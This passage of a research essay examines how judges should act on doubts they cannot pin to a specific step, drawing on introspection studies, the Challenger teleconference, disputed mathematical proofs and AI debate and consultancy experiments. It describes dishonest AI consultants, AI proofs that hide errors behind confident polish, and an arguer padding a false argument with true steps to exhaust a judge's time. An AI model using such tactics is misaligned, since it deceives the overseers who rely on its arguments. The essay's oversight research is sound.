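People can also sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with their judgment. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned the stockings' position as a reason, and virtually all denied that it could have affected them.

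Another of their experiments is closer to judging an argument. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half cold and intolerant. Most of those who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who disliked him denied that this had affected their view of his accent, and thought the accent had made them dislike him. A judge who dislikes a conclusion could similarly start to find one step weak, and then sincerely name that step as the reason for rejecting the argument.

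Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that critics of introspection confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might correctly report that the last pair seemed smoother without knowing that its position made it seem so. Even if this defense of introspection succeeds, a judge who can't tell what caused a doubt may not know whether the argument caused it.

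Research on choice blindness seems to show people defending choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and explain why. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants objected in only 13% of these trials, and in the rest they usually gave reasons for choosing the face they had been handed.

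Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, think that many people notice such swaps and say nothing. In their computer version of the experiment, 41 people chose between photographs and faced eight swaps each. Participants reported 56% of the swaps immediately and afterwards correctly identified 83% of the rest. Their pupils also widened at unreported swaps. Johansson, however, told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had confirmed that people really missed the swaps.

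*Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports 238 swaps. Participants detected 19% immediately and 37% only in retrospect, and they never detected 39%.

Grassi and colleagues' explanation implies that people know their own minds better, but it doesn't remove the problem for a rule that demands reasons. Ten of their participants never mentioned a swap during the experiment, but all ten later said they had noticed. Eight of them said they had made up reasons for photographs they hadn't chosen, mostly because they thought this was part of the experiment. Of 13 participants who reported some swaps but not others, 11 said they had sometimes kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key. A judge who senses an error may also assume the mistake is their own, especially if the arguer is supposed to be more capable.

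People can describe their reasons well in some conditions. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine listed features, then rate how much each feature had mattered to them. The average correlation between these ratings and the weights that best explained the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. People were also more accurate about their own choices than observers who had seen all of them.

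This task gave participants a list of everything that could have mattered. A judge reading an argument usually has no such list, but developers could number the steps and ask the judge to rate how suspicious each one seems. Rating steps would probably be easier for the judge than explaining a doubt from scratch.

An invented objection can do harm whether or not the argument is sound. If the argument is sound, the judge rejects it for a false reason that looks more convincing than a hunch. If it is flawed, the arguer can defend the step the judge named, and under a strict rule the flawed argument then wins. The three radiologists who were right about a mass but clicked on a harmless feature could have lost this way. AI critics also sometimes invent flaws when asked to find one.

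### A longer argument takes longer to search

Suppose the judge who suspected 30 of the 100 arguments now has to search all 30 for a faulty step. Each argument has 20 steps, and checking a step takes five minutes. If each flawed argument has one faulty step in a random position, and the judge always recognises it, searching the 14 flawed arguments takes about 12 hours. The 16 sound ones take about 27 hours, because the judge has to check every step. The judge therefore spends more than two thirds of the time on sound arguments.

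The arguer can also exploit any time limit on the judge. In four hours, this judge can check 48 steps, enough to cover all of a 20-step argument. In a 200-step argument with one faulty step, the judge has only a 24% chance of reaching it. Under "show where, or accept", the arguer can raise a false argument's chance of acceptance from zero to 76% by adding 180 true steps. An AI system can write those steps much faster than a person can read them.

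A global objection avoids this problem, because counting the corners, edges and faces of a hollow cube takes the same time whether the proof it refutes has 20 steps or 2,000. Developers could also limit the length of arguments, or give the search to an opponent that reads as fast as the arguer writes.

### When having to explain helps

The effect of asking for reasons depends on the task. In a laboratory study that scored people's judgments objectively, McMackin and Slovic (2000, *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*) found that reasoning explicitly made people worse at an intuitive task and better at an analytic one.

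Much of checking an argument is analytic, since the judge can test whether the written premises and steps follow from one another. Sieck and colleagues cite studies in which students learned more by explaining worked examples to themselves. They also cite a study in which people did better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, when they had to give a reason for each move. Having to say why step 12 follows from step 11 could help a judge in the same way.

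Expecting to explain a judgment can also make people more thorough. In earlier research that Hoffmann and colleagues review, people who had to account for how they reached a judgment used more of the available information, but also paid more attention to irrelevant information. Using more information tended to help on analytic tasks, where people had to weigh and combine it. But Hoffmann and colleagues' own second experiment, with 110 people, used an analytic task and found no improvement.

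According to Mind Hacks' *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), giving reasons doesn't distort experts' feelings as it does other people's, because experts' intuitions and explicit reasoning agree. If the same is true of people judging AI arguments, asking for reasons will do the most harm to inexperienced judges, whose hunches are probably the least reliable anyway. Barnes's physics experts may be an exception, since they couldn't always explain their intuitions.

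Judges who look for the flaw also often find it, as the sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts and radiologists' full examinations show. When they find nothing, they may still discover that they misread a definition, which removes a false alarm. These are good reasons to ask every judge with a doubt to look for the faulty step, but not to drop the doubt if the search fails.

### The Challenger teleconference

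On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch Challenger the next morning. The main accounts of the teleconference are the 1986 report of the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, and *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a history by the sociologist Diane Vaughan.

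The engineers worried about the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. The forecast implied that the seals would be around 30°F. On the coldest previous launch, at 53°F, hot gas had blown past some of the first seals and left black soot behind them. The engineers argued that cold rubber would close the gap in the joint more slowly, and Thiokol recommended waiting until the seals were at least as warm as on that flight.

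NASA managers pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F. They asked Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, to quantify his concern. He told the Commission that he had no data to quantify it, but knew that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Thiokol's managers asked for a private break. During it, one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then reversed the recommendation not to launch. A joint in the right-hand booster failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

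The engineers named the part, explained how it could fail, and said what would make failure more likely, although the case is sometimes described as managers ignoring a hunch. Their objection would have satisfied a rule requiring them to say where the problem was, but they couldn't measure the danger. Boisjoly and the head of engineering, Robert Lund, both testified that they usually had to show that a launch was safe, and that this time they had to prove it was unsafe. In its final message to NASA, Thiokol called the temperature data inconclusive and recommended launching. The case is therefore mainly about who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear.

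Vaughan doesn't think the managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. In her account, everyone in NASA's engineering culture was expected to provide numbers, and the engineers had long worked by that standard themselves. An argument based on the appearance of soot looked weak, especially because Thiokol had told NASA that the joints were an acceptable risk. The case is famous because the engineers were right, so we can't use it to estimate how often similar doubts are false alarms.

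Better evidence was available that night. The discussion of temperature had concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and the damage seemed to occur in both warm and cold weather. The Commission also considered the flights without damage. Heat or gas had affected the O-rings on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, but on all four flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature had made no difference, there was about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven affected flights would include the four coldest. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results. Still, the managers had asked for this kind of number, and a day's delay might have given someone time to work it out.

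## How mathematicians reject proofs before finding the error

One false step invalidates a mathematical proof, but mathematicians sometimes reject a proof first and find the false step later, in one case more than 20 years later. Some of their reasons for doing so are much better than others.

### How mathematicians read a proof

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while judging short arguments in number theory. Four of the arguments were student proofs that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The other four were harder, and only two participants had time to read them all.

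Seven of the eight mathematicians looked at a proof's structure before checking individual lines. They asked what the proof assumed and whether an argument of that form could reach the conclusion. One student's proof began by assuming that n was a multiple of 3, which was what the student had to prove, and one mathematician rejected it on reaching that line. Rejections like this are fast, but the mathematician can say which step is wrong.

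The line-by-line check was looser than outsiders might imagine. Participants read 225 assertions that they could reasonably have questioned. They accepted 122 without comment, rejected 20 and couldn't decide about six. They were unsure about the other 77 at first, but then convinced themselves:

| How the mathematician settled the doubt | Assertions |
|---|---:|
| Proved the step | 15 |
| Reasoned informally from known properties | 33 |
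| Tried examples | 19 |
| Other ways | 10 |

One mathematician had to judge the claim that 3^a + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8 for every even a. He tried a = 2, got 10, and moved on. The claim is true, but a single example can't prove it. But in seven of the 19 cases, working through an example showed the mathematician why the step held in general, and in six others the mathematician looked for a counterexample and found none.

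For *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine research mathematicians. Several said they would read through a proof for the big picture before checking the details. Weber and Mejia-Ramos called this "zooming out" and used "zooming in" for filling in the reasoning between lines. If mathematicians do zoom out first, their sense that a proof is wrong could come from that overview, much as a radiologist gets a sense that a mammogram is abnormal from a half-second look.

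Eye-tracking studies have not found evidence that mathematicians skim a proof before reading it closely. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they judged six short proofs. A reader who skims first would look at the last line early, but on average the mathematicians first looked at it halfway through their reading time, and the students two thirds of the way through. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more than the students did, apparently to work out the unstated reasons connecting them. They also spent 45% of their time on formulas, compared with 55% for the students.

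Inglis and Alcock suggested that Weber's participants might have been describing how they read to understand a proof, or that short proofs might not need skimming. Later studies make both explanations less likely. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found negligible differences between reading to check a proof and reading to understand it. *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) tracked mathematicians' eye movements over entire research papers and found no evidence of skimming. Mathematicians may therefore be partly wrong about how they check proofs, as the shoppers were about why they chose a pair of stockings. They may still notice a proof's structure early, because the first line often makes it clear.

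### Disagreements about short proofs

Three of Inglis and Alcock's six proofs contained clear mistakes, and the mathematicians reliably rejected them. They disagreed about the other three. Six accepted and six rejected a short proof involving logarithms, so two mathematicians chosen at random from the 12 had a 55% chance of disagreeing about it.

Those who rejected it did not necessarily think it contained a false statement. One said "I bet it works", but couldn't tell which definitions the author was using. Weber's participants had a similar difficulty with a student proof that went straight from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n". All eight noticed the gap and knew a theorem that would fill it. Five rejected the proof, with some reservations, because they didn't know whether the student was entitled to use that theorem.

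Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, found that 109 mathematicians disagreed substantially about one undergraduate calculus proof. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians, who disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. Agreement on conventional proofs was much higher, at over 98%, according to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021).

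Anyone measuring how well judges detect flawed arguments has to decide what counts as a flaw. A mathematician who rejects a proof for leaving too much out has raised a false alarm if only false steps count, but has correctly detected a flaw if missing explanations count as well.

Mathematicians also judge a proof partly by who they think wrote it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they believed the author was a student or a fellow mathematician. Relying on an author's record is sensible when there isn't time to check everything, but it can leave errors undiscovered for years.

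In his talk *Univalent Foundations*, Vladimir Voevodsky (2014) described an error in one of his own papers. From 1993 onwards, several groups studied the paper in seminars and relied on it in their research, but none of them noticed that a key lemma was false. Voevodsky found the mistake himself in 1999 or 2000, while giving lectures at which his colleague Pierre Deligne was checking every step. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications. Voevodsky concluded that a technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and looks like arguments known to be correct.

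### Simpson's counterexample

Another of Voevodsky's mistakes drew one of the clearest global objections. He and Mikhail Kapranov announced a theorem in 1990 and published the full proof in 1991, according to *Publications*, the Institute for Advanced Study's list of Voevodsky's work. In October 1998, Carlos Simpson posted a paper showing that the theorem was false, but he couldn't say where the proof went wrong.

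The theorem was about describing shapes with algebra. Two shapes have the same homotopy type if, roughly speaking, stretching, bending and squashing can turn one into the other. An ∞-groupoid records the points of a shape, the paths between points, the deformations between paths, the deformations between those deformations, and so on. In a strict ∞-groupoid, the basic rules for combining these hold exactly, while in a weak one they need hold only up to a further deformation. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that strict ∞-groupoids were enough to describe every homotopy type.

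Simpson (1998), in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, showed that they can't describe an ordinary sphere. The heart of his argument is short. Let a and b be deformations that begin and end with the path that stays at a single point. They can be combined side by side, written a ∘ b, or one after the other, written a • b. Let e be the deformation that does nothing. One of the strict rules is:

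(a ∘ b) • (c ∘ d) = (a • c) ∘ (b • d)

Inserting e in two different ways gives:

a • b = (a ∘ e) • (e ∘ b) = (a • e) ∘ (e • b) = a ∘ b

a • b = (e ∘ a) • (b ∘ e) = (e • b) ∘ (a • e) = b ∘ a

So a ∘ b and b ∘ a have to be exactly equal. On a sphere, they are equal only up to a further deformation, and that deformation contains information about the sphere's shape that a strict groupoid loses. Simpson proved that if a strict groupoid did describe the sphere correctly up to dimension three, a certain group associated with the sphere would have a nonzero element, but topologists know that this group contains only zero.

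Mathematicians had made similar arguments before, but only about the standard method of turning a groupoid into a shape. Kapranov and Voevodsky had used a new method, and Simpson's argument covered every method that has a few basic properties. He concluded that if two propositions in the 1991 paper were true, its main result was false.

Voevodsky was not persuaded. He and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky recalled that it wasn't clear whether the error was in their paper or in Simpson's counterexample, because Simpson hadn't found a mistake in their proof. *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* also reports Simpson's conclusion that one of the two papers must contain an error.

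That uncertainty did not make the two possibilities equally likely. Suppose that, before comparing the papers, a reader thought there was a 20% chance of a serious error in the longer, sketchier proof and an independent 5% chance of one in Simpson's. The chance of an error in at least one was then 1 − 0.8 × 0.95, or 24%. Once the reader saw that the papers contradicted each other, the chance of an error rose to 0.20/0.24, or about 83%, for the longer proof and to about 21% for Simpson's. These numbers are invented, but similar reasoning could justify rejecting a proof without finding the faulty step.

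Other mathematicians seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Voevodsky says they stopped using his result, although nobody challenged him directly. He remained sure that he and Kapranov were right until the autumn of 2013, 15 years after Simpson posted his paper.

Finding the mistake took even longer. Hadzihasanovic (2020), in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, attributes the delay to the intricacy of the subject and the lack of detail in the 1991 proof. That proof had two halves, and Simpson's counterexample didn't show which half was wrong. Hadzihasanovic proved a version of the first half, so the fatal mistake had to be in the second. He then found it in a sentence of the proof of Lemma 3.4, the claim that a series of elementary changes would always turn one diagram into another, and gave a counterexample. Others had already suspected this lemma. Simon Henry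 had also identified specific mistakes in the proof, as *Semi-strictification of (∞, n)-categories* (2025) notes.

If mathematicians had to accept every proof in which they couldn't locate an error, a false theorem would have stood for almost 22 years after Simpson refuted it. His objection also helped with the search, because later readers knew from it that there was a mistake to find.

### A proof that would have proved too much

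On August 11, 2017, Norbert Blum, a computer scientist at the University of Bonn, posted a proof that P is not equal to NP. If P is not equal to NP, some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Most computer scientists believe this, so nobody could expect to refute Blum by finding a counterexample to his conclusion.

Blum started from established results showing that circuits built only from AND and OR gates must be enormous to solve certain problems, such as finding a large group of points in a network that are all connected to each other. He claimed that one method of proving this also worked for circuits with NOT gates, which can carry out any computation. If he was right, no efficient algorithm could solve those problems.

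Readers soon tried his reasoning on a function that Éva Tardos had described in 1988. The established method shows that circuits with only AND and OR gates must also be enormous to compute this function, but circuits with NOT gates can compute it efficiently. Blum's extension would therefore have proved that an easy function was hard. On August 30, 19 days after posting the paper, Blum added a notice saying that the proof was wrong and that he needed time to explain the mistake precisely.

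Simpson's objection showed that a theorem was false, but the objection to Blum showed only that his argument couldn't establish his conclusion. That made it an undercutting defeater. It didn't identify the faulty step, though it suggested that the problem was in his extension to circuits with NOT gates. Blum may also have found the objection easier to accept because it relied on a result that experts had known for almost 30 years, whereas Voevodsky had to weigh his own proof against a new one.

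Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, had expressed a much less specific doubt before the paper's flaw was widely known. He wrote on his blog that he would bet $200,000 against the proof, as he had in 2010 against another claimed proof that P is not equal to NP. He was right both times, but the bet gave readers no argument to check, so they could consider only his expertise, his willingness to lose money and the long history of failed proofs.

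In *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* (2010), Aaronson suggested ways to make such doubts more specific, such as asking why the proof doesn't also apply to similar problems known to be easy. An author who can't answer may have made the kind of mistake that Tardos's function exposed. A judge without the skill to find a faulty step could still ask this question if someone knew of a suitable easy problem.

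### Referees who were 99% certain

The referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture had no such objection. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills a larger share of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Hales announced the proof in 1998, having completed it with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 300 pages of text and a lot of computer code and data.

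The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of 12 referees. After about four years, the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that the referees were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that they had "run out of energy". The journal published the proof in 2005.

The referees' remaining 1% of doubt wasn't about any particular step, so Hales had nothing specific to answer. He responded in 2003 by starting Flyspeck, a project to rewrite the whole proof in a form that a computer could verify. Hales and his collaborators published a list of errors in the original proof in 2010 and finished the computer-checked version in August 2014. The errors did not overturn the theorem, so rejecting it would have been a mistake, but the referees were right not to certify every detail.

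### A named step and no agreement

In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, more than 500 pages in all, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that when whole numbers a, b and c have no common factor and a + b = c, c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and their product is 30.

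Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days discussing the proof with Mochizuki in Kyoto in March 2018. In *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018), they identified what they considered a fatal gap in the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Mochizuki's argument uses several copies of the real numbers. Scholze and Stix argued that when one keeps track of how the copies correspond, the inequality he needs becomes useless. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified his theory by treating some objects as identical when the theory had to keep them separate. His own institute's journal accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021, but many number theorists still regarded the conjecture as unproved.

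This objection meets the strictest requirement for a located objection, since it gives the paper and the corollary, but it didn't settle the dispute. To judge it, a reader has to understand enough of Mochizuki's theory to decide whether the simplification is fair. Weber's participants all saw the gap in a five-line student proof, but they similarly disagreed about whether to accept the proof.

Neither Simpson nor Blum's critics named a faulty step, but their objections were easier to assess than one that did. When a judge doubts a proof, it may therefore be more useful to ask whether someone else can check the reason than whether the judge can name the step. A reader can follow Simpson's equations without relying on his reputation, and could discover if he was wrong. A judge who reports only a feeling gives the reader nothing comparable to check.

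A checkable objection can still be wrong. Kapranov and Voevodsky thought they had answered one like Simpson's, and a judge might propose a counterexample that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. But the author can then identify the condition it fails to meet, and others can check that reply.

### What a proof checker changes

In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks that every inference in a proof follows from the rules of logic. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result. A person who can't yet prove a step can leave a placeholder, and Lean warns that the proof is incomplete. Other people can then work through the list of unfinished steps.

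Formal checking can turn a vague doubt into a specific one. In 2020, Scholze asked others to check one of his theorems in Lean. According to slides from Lean (2026), he had spent much of 2019 on the proof, "almost getting crazy over it", and still had small doubts. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the part that worried him most in about six months and finished the whole theorem in July 2022. His doubts were unfounded, but the check was a much better reason to dismiss them than rereading his own proof would have been.

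AI has made this kind of check much faster. Flyspeck took more than 11 years. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. As *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes, dozens of AI agents directed by Axiom Math's staff completed the work in 24 days. They also found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

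Michael Aschbacher, who helped to complete the human proof, had expected such errors. He wrote in 2005 that people can't write an argument that long without making mistakes, so the chance that it contained an error was essentially 100%. But he thought any one error was very unlikely to be hard to fix, so the theorem was very unlikely to be false. A judge who suspects that a very long proof contains a mistake may be right and still have little reason to reject its conclusion.

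A formal check fails at a definite location, but the failure doesn't always show that the original proof is wrong, because the person or AI translating the proof may not have understood how to fill in a step. An attempt to settle the abc dispute this way could run into some of the same uncertainty. De Moura, Lean's creator, lists Mochizuki's theory among Lean projects and does not mark it as completed. A formal proof that passed the check would be strong evidence for Mochizuki if it ended in the standard statement of the abc conjecture, but a failed attempt might leave both sides arguing over whether the translators had represented his theory correctly.

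A successful check doesn't show that the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because those can't be negative. Dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions are convenient and consistent, but a reader who doesn't know them can misunderstand a theorem.

Sometimes the error is in the original question. In late 2025, an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof for a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős had stated the problem in several papers, some of which left out an important condition. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out that the version without the condition followed from a known result. The formal proof was correct, but it solved an easier problem than the one Erdős probably intended.

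A judge who still feels uneasy about a formally checked proof should examine the statement and its definitions. The classification theorem says that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. If someone defined one of the families too broadly, the computer could verify a much weaker theorem. Reading the definitions takes expertise, but far less time than reading the proof's 15,000 pages.

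### Judging proofs written by AI

Many AI-written proofs still need human readers. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which leaves nearly 400 without it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

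OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, about 0.4% of the total, but this isn't an estimate of the error rate because experts could not have studied all the others in a day. Retraction Watch reported that the same sign error affected all three, so the withdrawals weren't independent either. A proof checker can easily catch a sign error that a reader may not sense.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Terence Tao doubted that a mathematician's instinct for bad proofs works as well on proofs written by AI. A person's bad proof, he said, usually contains basic mistakes that quickly give it away. He said an AI-written proof can look flawless but contain errors that are hard to spot and, once found, so foolish that no person would have made them. He suggested that training had taught the models to produce text that looks correct. He also said mathematicians have a kind of sense of smell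 for approaches that won't work, which he thought AI systems lacked.

Yang-Hui He, a mathematician who tested OpenAI's o4-mini model that year, had a similar worry. He told *Scientific American* that the model had mastered "proof by intimidation", meaning that it stated its conclusions so confidently that people might be afraid to question them.

Both were describing models from 2025, and the systems of late 2026 are much better at mathematics. Their proofs may contain fewer foolish errors, but a reader's instinct still has to be tested on the new proofs. Readers who relied on polished writing as a sign of careful reasoning will miss more errors if it no longer is one. If they instead distrust all polished AI writing, they will reject more correct proofs as the models improve.

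Clumsy writing may be just as misleading. In June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used one of the company's models to write a complete Lean proof of a counterexample to a conjecture by Erdős. Some of the code was horrible to read, but the proof was correct.

Mathematicians' instincts about the mathematics itself should carry over to AI-written proofs better than their instincts about style. Tardos's function would be just as damaging to Blum's argument if an AI model had written the argument, and a strict groupoid would still fail to describe a sphere, however polished the proof. A mathematician who feels that an AI-written proof is too easy can ask what else the same method would prove. If it would prove something false, other people can confirm the objection without knowing who wrote the proof or sharing the mathematician's instincts.

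## What judges do with their doubts in debate and consultancy experiments

Suppose two judges each read 100 arguments, half of them flawed. The first accepts all the sound arguments and 20 of the flawed ones. The second rejects all the flawed arguments and 20 of the sound ones. Both are right 80% of the time, but the first should probably give more weight to doubt and the second less. Experiments on debate and consultancy usually report only overall accuracy, which is the same for both judges, so researchers need to count the two kinds of error separately. Formal analyses of debate can't supply these counts. As Zhang and colleagues point out, they treat the human's judgments as correct by definition, so the human can't raise a false alarm.

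### Honest and dishonest consultants

If half the human consultants in the study by Michael and colleagues were honest, the judges' 74% accuracy and 60% hit rate imply that they rejected only about 12% of the honest ones. With GPT-4 as the consultant, they rejected more of both kinds:

| Consultant | Dishonest cases rejected | Honest cases rejected | Likelihood ratio | d′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
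| Human | 60% | 12% | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 26% | 3.3 | 1.8 |

Judges were better at telling an honest GPT-4 from a dishonest one, but they were also more willing to reject it, so each rejection was weaker evidence of dishonesty. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly, and a judge who caught it in a lie could conclude that it was dishonest. When GPT-4 was honest, there was no lie to catch, and the judge's general distrust of it might remain. This distrust probably led judges to reject some of the honest cases.

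Michael and colleagues also examined about 25 mistaken verdicts in each format. In 24% of the mistaken consultancies and 29% of the mistaken debates, the dishonest side had appealed to a false intuition of the judge's, so following a hunch contributed to some of the errors. Having an opponent who could point out the flaw didn't always help either, because in 38% of the mistaken debates the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater.

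None of the categories covers judges who suspected that a consultant was dishonest but accepted the consultant's answer anyway. But the judges agreed that consultancies felt much harder than debates, because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding something. Many of them probably had doubts that they could neither confirm nor dismiss.

The judges' scores suggest that they should have kept more of that doubt. Each judge gave a probability for each answer and scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right one, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Someone who says 50% every time scores −1, before any penalty. A judge who is right 74% of the time scores about −0.83 by always claiming to be 74% sure, but −1.18 by always claiming to be 95% sure, because confident mistakes lose so many points. The average score was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24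 in human consultancies. As Michael and colleagues note, the average consultancy judge would have done better by giving each answer 50% at the start.

### What an unsure judge can do

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of reading questions, but AI models did all the arguing. In the main test, 21 human judges made 953 judgments. They were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. AI judges were right 76% of the time after debates, 54% after consultancies, and 48% with only the question and answers.

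In consultancies, judges' most common mistake was failing to get a key quotation out of a dishonest consultant. When Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive by generating several arguments and picking the most convincing, consultants defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones. In debates, the most common cause of mistakes was a weak argument from the honest side.

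These judges also gave their confidence in each verdict, on a scale from 5% to 95%. In debates where people only read the transcript, Khan and colleagues found that discarding every verdict with less than 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Out of 1,000 verdicts, that would set aside about 81 mistakes and 269 correct answers. If we treat low confidence as a suspicion that the verdict is wrong, it has a hit rate of about 68%, a false-alarm rate of about 31%, and a likelihood ratio of 2.2. Reversing all 350 doubtful verdicts would do much more harm than good, since more than three quarters of them were right. Sending them to a second judge would mean rechecking about a third of the verdicts to cover about two thirds of the mistakes.

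In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models to judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. They also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, as it would in ordinary use. They worried that a weak judge would tend to accept whichever answer the consultant chose, so training on the judge's verdicts could amplify the consultant's mistakes. Debate was less likely to amplify mistakes in this way. They also warned that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat when experimenters make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time.

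### Adding a critic

Elasky and colleagues ran consultancy and debate without assigning anyone a wrong answer to defend. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule that transforms coloured grids. In consultancy, this model then defended its solution to a weaker judge. In debate, a critic also read the solution and could agree or disagree with it. The judge could see the whole problem, and hidden tests or a hidden answer determined whether the solution was correct.

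They tested five pairs of models and report errors as shares of all cases. In three pairs, adding the critic reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while wrongful rejections stayed roughly level. The effect looks larger when each error is divided by the number of cases in which it could occur:

| Solver / judge | Task | Wrong answers rejected: consultancy | With critic | Right answers rejected: consultancy | With critic |
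|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 39% | 67% | 5% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Logic | 51% | 78% | 1% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Logic | 30% | 53% | 4% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 58% | 58% | 7% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 62% | 57% | 16% | 12% |

In the first three consultancies, the judges doubted too little: they rarely rejected a right answer but accepted about half or more of the wrong ones. With a critic, they caught many more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. For the larger Qwen pair, d′, which measures how well the judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 1.4 to 2.1, so the judge hadn't just become more willing to reject answers.

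A solver's own explanation, by contrast, removed most of the Opus judge's unjustified doubts and about half of its justified ones. Before the explanation, the judge rejected 59% of the wrong logic answers and 35% of the right ones. Afterwards, it rejected 30% and 4%. The Gemini judge's rejection rates also fell, from 65% and 17% to 51% and 1%.

Further argument after the critic's first statement made almost no difference to the three pairs that benefited. In the weakest pair, it made the judge less doubtful, changing 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and only 28 the other way, but the error rate stayed about the same.

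The critic was less useful when the judge was stronger. Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen 35B judge with the 122B model, which had also written and criticised the solutions. The new judge was much better at judging consultancies, and debate's advantage over consultancy shrank by about three quarters. Giving the original judge a second consultant with a separate solution did not significantly improve its performance.

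### Does the measure favour debate?

Elasky and colleagues' main measure is macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores. The F1 score for wrong answers is:

F1 = 2 × wrong answers rejected / (2 × wrong answers rejected + wrong answers accepted + right answers rejected)

The F1 score for right answers uses the same formula, with right and wrong answers swapped. Out of 1,000 solutions by the larger Qwen model, about 264 were wrong. With a critic, the judge rejected about 177 of these, along with 34 right ones. That gives an F1 of 354/475, or 0.75, for wrong answers and 0.92 for right answers, so macro-F1 is 0.83. A judge that accepted everything would be right 74% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.42, because its F1 for wrong answers would be zero.

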